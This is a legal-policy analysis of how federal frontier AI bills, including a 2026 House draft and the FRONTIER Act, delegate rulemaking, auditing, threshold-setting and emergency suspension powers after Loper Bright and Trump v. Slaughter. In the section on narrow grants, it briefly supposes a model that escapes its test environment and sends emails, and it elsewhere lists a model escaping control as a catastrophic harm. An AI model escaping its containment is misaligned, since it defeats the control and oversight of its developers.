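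> A frontier model is an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough computing power that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with that many operations in 2024.

This is close to the California bill SB 1047 as the state senate passed it in May 2024. The new model probably qualifies, because it performs far better than anything from 2024. But its developer could argue that the clause depends on what people would expect from a given quantity of computing power, and that before the new method, nobody expected much from 10^24 operations. A judge would have to choose between those readings, and would give the department's view weight only to the extent that its reasoning was persuasive.

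The department would also want to publish a number each year so that developers knew whether the clause covered their models. If training became three times as efficient every year, after four years a developer could match the 2024 model with 10^26 ÷ 3^4 operations, or about 1.2 × 10^24. But the clause names no agency, so the department would have to argue that Congress had implicitly authorized it to turn that estimate into a binding threshold. Such arguments have been weaker since Loper Bright, and scholars still disagree about when courts should accept them. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Can There Still Be "Implicit Delegation After Loper Bright"?* discusses a Professor Stephenson's proposal to decide the question with a doctrine that predates Chevron. The clause probably covers the model, but it is much less certain that a court would uphold the yearly number.

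> A frontier model is an AI model whose training cost more than $100 million in computing and used more operations than a threshold the Secretary of Commerce sets by rule.

The final version of SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, used roughly this design. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the cost floor. Under such a design, Commerce would have clear authority to lower the compute threshold below 10^24 operations, but the cost floor would still exclude the new model. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, 10^24 cost about $1 million, and cheaper computing would reduce that further. A rule that ignored the floor would almost certainly fail.

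Without the floor, the department could cover the new model by lowering the compute threshold, but the lower threshold would also cover every weak model trained with as much compute, and a court might find that unreasonable. Switching to a capability test would avoid this problem but would probably exceed the department's authority, because Congress let it change only the threshold.

> A frontier model is an AI model that meets the technical conditions that the Secretary of Commerce defines and updates as needed.

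This wording comes from the 2023 executive order, and LawAI uses it in a hypothetical where the department has relied on a compute threshold for ten years and now adds a capability test. A test score is arguably a "technical condition", so the text seems to allow the change. The developer would invoke the major questions doctrine, arguing that the department had never claimed this power before and was extending a licensing system to a valuable new class of products. LawAI thinks a court "with deregulatory inclinations" might agree that the authorization was not clear enough.

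The department would have good answers, because the statute is about AI, the subject is within the department's field, and Congress gave it the power to define this very term. Barrett would probably find that sufficient in context, but Gorsuch might not. This is the hardest of the five cases to predict.

The clause is also the most vulnerable to a nondelegation challenge, because it contains no standard for choosing one model over another. A court would look for a policy and boundaries elsewhere in the law, and a clear statement that licensing exists to prevent certain catastrophic harms would probably be enough under the current test. The executive order's general definition supplied this kind of guidance, but a drafter who copied only the phrase about technical conditions would leave it out.

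> The Secretary of Commerce shall by rule define "frontier model", and update the definition as needed, to identify general-purpose AI models that could cause mass casualties or disable critical infrastructure. The Secretary shall consider training compute, computing power used in operation, and results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and may use either of the other measures in place of training compute. The definition may include a class of models only if the Secretary finds that models in that class could cause such harm. Until the first rule takes effect, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

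Here the department can cover the new model through a test of dangerous capabilities, because Congress named that alternative in advance. A major questions challenge would probably fail, provided the law also states the licensing requirement plainly. A nondelegation challenge would very probably fail under current law, because the clause sets a policy and limits the department's authority, much like the "evolving" definition of universal service.

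The required finding strengthens the statute's legal defense more than the list of factors does. Gorsuch objected that an agency can weigh a list of factors to reach almost any result. With a required finding, a judge can check whether the department made it and had evidence for it. The finding should also help under his *Gundy* standard, though this is less certain because the Court has never adopted that standard. The developer's best challenge would be a factual one, arguing that the department had poor evidence that this class of models could cause mass casualties or disable infrastructure.

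A future breakthrough could still make all three measures useless, so Congress could let the department adopt further measures "consistent with" the purpose and the required finding. The 1996 communications law has a similar provision for additional principles, and the Supreme Court accepted it because the new principles could not change the statute's other limits. A measure Congress never named would still be easier to challenge under the major questions doctrine than one it named.

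### Should the statute tell courts to defer?

Before Loper Bright, Bullock proposed another kind of protection, in which Congress could direct courts to accept a named agency's reasonable reading of named provisions. This would restore Chevron for part of one law. *Autopsy of a Doctrine*, a San Diego Law Review note (Edmond 2025), goes further and proposes writing Chevron-like deference into the founding statute of a new AI agency. It argues that AI differs enough from other regulated technologies to justify this. New Lines Institute's *How the U.S. Should Regulate AI After the End of Chevron Deference* also recommends that Congress codify Chevron at least partially.

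The legal argument for such a clause is that Loper Bright rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress can make exceptions to its own statutes. Bullock wrote that Congress could "probably" codify Chevron. The doubt is constitutional. Several justices had written opinions before 2024 arguing that Chevron was unconstitutional, according to *The Demise of Deference*, a Harvard Law Review comment. Loper Bright did not settle the constitutional question, so a judge who believes that the Constitution reserves the interpretation of law to judges could refuse to follow the clause.

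An express power to define a term, which Loper Bright allows, gives most of the benefit of a deference clause without this risk. A deference clause would help mainly with words whose ambiguity nobody noticed. Suppose the law lets Commerce define "frontier model" but not "developer", and a company heavily modifies a model that another company built. With a deference clause, the department's reasonable view of who counts as the developer would prevail. A drafter could get nearly the same protection by letting the department define any term in the licensing provisions, as long as those provisions still limited what it could do. Deference also might not help with a major question, since the Food and Drug Administration lost its tobacco case while Chevron was still in force.

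On the day of the Loper Bright decision, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published *Supreme Court's Chevron Ruling Underscores the Need for Clear Congressional Action* (2024). In it, the group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, called on Congress to expressly let a technically literate regulator adjust policy as AI changes, and he offered section 6(g) of the group's model legislation as suggested language. Such language works best alongside specific powers, because a general declaration that Congress wants a flexible regulator would not by itself make clear to a court whether the regulator may replace a compute threshold with a capability test.

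### Deadlines and reauthorization

Authority to update a definition is of little use if the update arrives too late. After notice and comment, a final rule usually takes another 30 to 60 days to go into effect, and White House review of major rules typically adds several months. Congress can shorten or waive each of these steps by statute and set a deadline for the final rule. Agencies can also skip some steps for "good cause". In October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China.

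The wording of the duty also matters, because an agency can complete a reassessment without changing anything. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend its thresholds, while California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment, as the Center for Data Innovation notes. A tight deadline is risky too, since a rushed rule is more likely to have gaps in its evidence that a challenger can exploit. The final version of SB 1047 limited the damage from delay by keeping its original definition in force until the state agency adopted a new one. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper argues that updating may not be easy even for an agency with the power to do it, and recommends regulating AI companies instead of individual models.

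Periodic reauthorization would bring the question back to Congress and let it correct uses or readings of the statute that it disagrees with. In 2020 the law professors Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker argued that Congress should regularly renew the statutes that govern agencies, because presidents and agencies use broad old delegations in ways that neither the original Congress nor the current one would approve. Walker adds in *Revisiting Delegation and Time* (2026) that courts now pose a similar problem, because their independent readings of a statute may also depart from what Congress wanted.

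A five-year cycle would have given Congress an occasion to revisit the compute threshold before LawAI's new kind of model appeared in year ten. But a deadlocked Congress might let the law expire, ending the license requirement. It would be safer if only the agency's power to issue new definitions expired, while the license requirement and the latest definition stayed in force. Developers would still know which models needed a license, and Congress would still have a reason to act, because the definition would become more outdated each year without a vote.

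## How the 2026 frontier AI bills delegate power

Two texts by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, contain such delegations. In June 2026 they circulated a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. On July 23 they and four colleagues introduced a shorter bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It came out of the same negotiations, according to an announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

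The bill appears to still be in committee as of early December 2026. The House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no further action as of early September. Later that month, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. In June, the House Science Committee approved a separate Obernolte bill that would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an AI testing office in the Commerce Department, into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

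### The draft's general power to write rules

Both texts define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Both address "catastrophic risk", roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Under the draft, a developer with over $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces that risk. It would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor licensed by CAISI.

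The draft divides rulemaking between the Secretary of Commerce and the director of CAISI. The Secretary "shall prescribe such regulations as are necessary to carry out" the transparency section, and these may cover the "minimum quality" of developers' reports and the "thresholds" and "methodologies" for handling catastrophic risk. The director has a similar general power over auditing and must also write rules on listed subjects, such as auditors' conflicts of interest. The list ends with a catch-all for "any other rules reasonably necessary to the administration" of the auditing system.

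Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers this rulemaking power the draft's main improvement on state law. Illinois also requires audits of frontier developers, but its statute doesn't explicitly authorize any agency to write rules, so the system depends on phrases such as "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Since each developer chooses and pays its auditor, Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause the least trouble. CAISI could counter that pressure with conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of revoking a license.

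California has a similar problem with published frameworks. A company can comply by touching on every required topic without saying much about any, and Bullock gives xAI's framework as an example. New York's law gives a state financial regulator some rulemaking power, but Bullock doubts that the regulator could oversee California software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could.

This is a comparison of legal powers, and Bullock concedes that their value depends on a department whose secretary had shown little interest in AI safety. The draft would also block state laws on AI model development for three years, which Bullock thought was too much for the states to give up in exchange for these powers. The FRONTIER Act would take less from the states, because it would block only state laws on the subjects it covers itself.

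### When a developer ignores its auditor

Under the draft, a developer could owe up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an auditor, give it access, report on the audit or keep records. The draft specifies no penalty for rejecting the auditor's advice. Bullock thinks CAISI might try to create one under its general rulemaking power, but warns that courts have been skeptical of agencies that read such grants broadly. Bullock would much prefer "a clear statutory enforcement hook."

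Suppose an auditor finds that a model's safeguards against bioweapons requests don't work, and recommends delaying its release. The developer files its report on time and releases the model anyway. CAISI then issues a rule that makes auditors' recommendations binding. CAISI's best support for the rule would be the draft's instruction to write "provisions regarding circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". The developer would reply that only auditors hold licenses, so the phrase is about correcting auditors, and that Congress didn't include ignoring a recommendation in its list of violations that carry penalties. The developer would probably win, and might not need the major questions doctrine.

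Bullock reported that Trahan's office was open to fixing this, but the FRONTIER Act leaves most of the gap. A developer has 14 days to tell its auditor what it has done or will do about each recommendation, and the auditor then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The developer can face a penalty for not responding, but the text doesn't clearly require it to act on the recommendations. One clause lets an auditor keep its license after a model proves unsafe if the developer had ignored adequate advice. A judge could easily conclude that Congress foresaw such refusals and chose not to punish them. The government would cite the bill's passing reference to "corrective action obligations", but that is weak support for a large fine.

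Congress could close the gap with one sentence requiring developers to carry out any corrective action a named official orders after making a specific finding. The official, not the auditor, should hold this power. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court accepted a private company's role in running the telephone subsidy fund because the commission kept the final say.

The bill also requires a yearly audit of whether each large developer follows its own framework, in a provision that closely follows the Illinois law. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", a phrase Bullock also quotes from the Illinois law, and no government official licenses these auditors or sets their qualifications. The bill does forbid financial ties between the auditor and the developer, and any payment that depends on the audit's result.

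### The FRONTIER Act, power by power

The FRONTIER Act drops the draft's general rulemaking clauses and gives most of the specific powers to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Framework duties apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending need a licensed IVO.

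| Power | Who holds it | Condition in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Set minimum requirements for frameworks | Under Secretary | Rules due in 180 days, with a yearly review |
| License and oversee IVOs | Under Secretary | Rules due in 180 days; applicant must be independent and have an adequate plan |
| Set criteria for when a change to a model or framework triggers new duties | Under Secretary | Rules due in 180 days |
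| Raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds | Under Secretary | Level "best calculated" to cover those who pose catastrophic risk |
| Order an extra IVO assessment | Under Secretary | Needed to check findings, corrective actions or changes in risk |
| Suspend or restrict a model | Secretary of Commerce | "Imminent catastrophic risk" |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes the bill's rulemaking authority as "narrow" and says it exists "to carry out the Act". The bill's text is narrower than that, because it allows rules only on listed subjects. The one catch-all kept from the draft is limited to the licensing and oversight of IVOs.

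No court has considered any of this language, so the predictions below about how the powers would fare are inferences from the bills' text and earlier cases.

The power to license IVOs looks secure. Anyone who wants to act as one "shall obtain a license from the Under Secretary", and the bill lists findings for granting and revoking licenses. It also defines the goal: a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk. This goal is vague, but courts have accepted vaguer guidance under the nondelegation doctrine.

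The trouble is more likely to be practical. Before issuing a license, the Under Secretary must find that every element of the applicant's plan is "adequate to ensure" acceptable risk mitigation in the models it assesses. Given the state of AI testing, the Under Secretary may find it hard to honestly say that about any plan. A delay in licensing would also delay the duty to hire an IVO, which begins no earlier than a year after the first suitable license. If the rules alone take the full 180 days, the duty cannot begin until about eighteen months after the law passes.

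The power to write criteria for a "substantial modification" of a model is about as safe as a delegation can be, because it is very close to the power to define a term, which *Loper Bright* expressly protects. The sponsors' published copy mistakenly cites "subsection (t)" of a definitions section whose entries are numbered, but a judge would see that Congress meant definition 20, since t is the 20th letter of the alphabet. The list of punishable violations for the largest developers also includes a subsection on state attorneys general, which imposes no duties on developers, and omits the neighboring one on keeping records. This error could matter more, because courts are less willing to add a missing penalty than to correct a letter.

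### How far "minimum requirements" can go

A challenger would have a stronger argument against rules on frameworks. A developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so a rule about the framework's contents can also control the developer's conduct. A rule requiring each framework to list the developer's tests and the person who approves a release would be easy to defend. But if the Under Secretary required every framework to include a promise not to release a model that fails a particular biology test, developers would call this a licensing system hidden in a section titled "Transparency and reporting", which covers "information relating to how" they manage risk.

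The government would answer that the bill defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risk, and that minimum requirements for mitigation must include some mitigation. The Court could accept or reject this argument. Justice Barrett might find the government's reading natural in context, while Justice Gorsuch would probably want Congress to have mentioned conditions on release.

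The bill also doesn't clearly tie its penalties to the Under Secretary's rules. According to the summary, frameworks must conform to the minimum requirements in those rules. But the section that imposes the duty lists its own requirements and never refers to the rules, and the fine of up to $1 million a day is for violating that section. A court would probably enforce rules that fill in the listed requirements, but a rule that added something new, like the biology test, would be much easier to resist. Adding "and with the regulations issued under section 3(b)" to the duty would remove this doubt, though not the dispute over how far the rules can go.

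### Thresholds that only go up

The Under Secretary may "increase" the compute threshold but has no stated power to lower it. The June draft gave no official the power to change it, and CAISI's director could only recommend new definitions to Congress. LawAI advises letting an agency keep the definition of "frontier model" current. Neither text does this, so neither could cover the hypothetical model that needs only 10^24 operations.

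This delegation is legally very safe, because an agency that can only shrink the group it regulates can hardly be accused of seizing a major new power. But the instructions don't fit that limit. The Under Secretary must choose the level that best covers models posing catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", and more efficient training is a reason to lower a compute threshold, which would enlarge the regulated group.

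The mismatch could produce a lawsuit. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27, and two years later a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations proved dangerous, the Under Secretary might try to return to 10^26. Agencies can normally repeal their own rules, and the instruction to choose the best level supports doing so. The developer would argue that the word "increase" doesn't permit a reduction, and that the reviews required every two years cover only whether "an increase is warranted". Congress could prevent the dispute by allowing any threshold at or above 10^26.

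### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest power is in Section 8, which allows the Secretary of Commerce to issue an order "suspending or restricting" the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order can cover part of a model's use, such as access by certain people, or apply only while specified safeguards are missing.

The process begins with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. It then has ten days from service of the order to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide and must show "adequate evidence". If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, five days before the provisional order expires on day 45. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final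 order by then, with a written finding and its factual basis. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time.

Violations cost up to $10 million per day. A willful violator also faces a fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison.

The basic power should survive a major questions challenge. Unlike the statute in the tariff case, the bill names both the power and the official who holds it. A challenger would do better to attack the finding of an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Because "present or impending" describes the risk rather than the harm, the definition literally covers any model that poses a material risk today, even if the harm is years away. A developer would argue that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless.

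The bill gives the Secretary no power to define "imminent." It refers to "methods" the Secretary may publish for assessing risk, but these don't determine what counts as imminent. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide that independently, and the bill's prison term is a reason to choose the narrower reading. If Congress wants the Secretary to act months before an expected harm, it should say so in the definition.

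The limits on court review would draw a separate challenge. Courts can hear only constitutional claims until there is a final order, so a developer could lose a model for up to 45 days, more than twice the length of the Fable 5 restrictions, without a judge reviewing the strength of the evidence. The limits are probably constitutional, because courts have long allowed the government to act first in an emergency if a prompt hearing follows. But a developer that received neither notice nor a fair hearing would have a serious argument against them.

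In return, developers get a promise that no other law authorizes such an order unless it expressly refers to section 8. This limit binds the president as well as the agencies, but it covers only actions based substantially on imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who wanted to use export controls again could say they were keeping a model away from a foreign military, and a court would then have to decide whether that was the real reason.

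### What the narrow grants give up

The June draft would handle minor unforeseen incidents better than the FRONTIER Act. Both require developers to report a "loss of control" of a model, but neither defines the phrase. Suppose a model being tested gets out of its test environment, sends a few emails and stops when an engineer notices. Under the draft, Commerce could issue a rule on whether that counts, using its power to carry out the section. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary may prescribe a report's format and contents but has no clear power to decide which events developers must report. The question might first come up in a lawsuit over daily fines, where a judge would have to answer it.

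The draft's flexibility is worth much less for large powers. Courts would probably not have read a general clause as letting CAISI make auditors' advice binding, let alone stop a release. It makes sense to name those powers individually, as section 8 does, and the bill loses little by omitting a general clause.

Congress could recover much of what the bill gives up by letting the Under Secretary define terms in the reporting section, provided no definition changes who is covered or creates a new penalty. That would settle the question of the escaped model's emails and leave a challenger very few grounds for attack.

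Even section 8 covers only harm that comes from a single incident and from one of a few causes, such as help with a weapon or a model escaping control, and no rule could change that. If a model contributed to a thousand separate frauds costing $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but the Secretary would struggle to call them one incident. The restriction helps the power survive in court, but Congress would have to act again if the danger took another form.

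### Who should hold the power after Trump v. Slaughter

On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the six-justice majority overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent for independent commissions. The majority reasoned that an agency exercises executive power when it issues rules for private parties, decides cases against them or sues them, and that the president must control such power. The same day, the court let Federal Reserve Board members keep their protection from at-will dismissal because of the institution's history.

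An AI regulator would do the things the majority called executive, and it has no such history. In *AI has no future without credible regulation*, Mukunda (2026) argues that the ruling makes a nonpartisan expert agency "functionally impossible", and that companies can plan around strict rules more easily than around rules that change with each president.

Neither the Obernolte text nor the Trahan text depends on the kind of job protection the court rejected, because the Secretary would appoint both CAISI's director and the Under Secretary, with no limits on firing them. The ruling left open whether the president can directly remove such lower-ranking officers, but a president can already dismiss the Secretary. A challenger could also argue that an Under Secretary who issues binding rules is a top officer, for whom the Constitution requires Senate confirmation. The Secretary's supervision probably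 answers this argument. Requiring Senate confirmation would remove the objection and give senators some influence over who gets the job.

After *Slaughter*, a drafter who gives an agency discretion should assume that the president will control how the agency uses it. According to the Congressional Research Service, both Gorsuch and the dissenters suggested that Congress might never have given agencies such broad powers if they had not been independent. Congress can still impose procedural limits. It could create a commission that needs a supermajority to act, although that may be too slow for an emergency. If it gives the power to a single official, it can require evidence, written reasons, a hearing and an expiry date, as section 8 does.

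The power to raise thresholds has fewer safeguards. A president who disliked the law could press the Under Secretary to raise the compute threshold until the law covered no one, and could replace an official who refused. Such a rule would violate the duty to keep dangerous models covered, but someone would have to sue to block it. Developers freed from regulation would have no reason to sue, and members of the public would struggle to prove the kind of personal injury that federal courts require.
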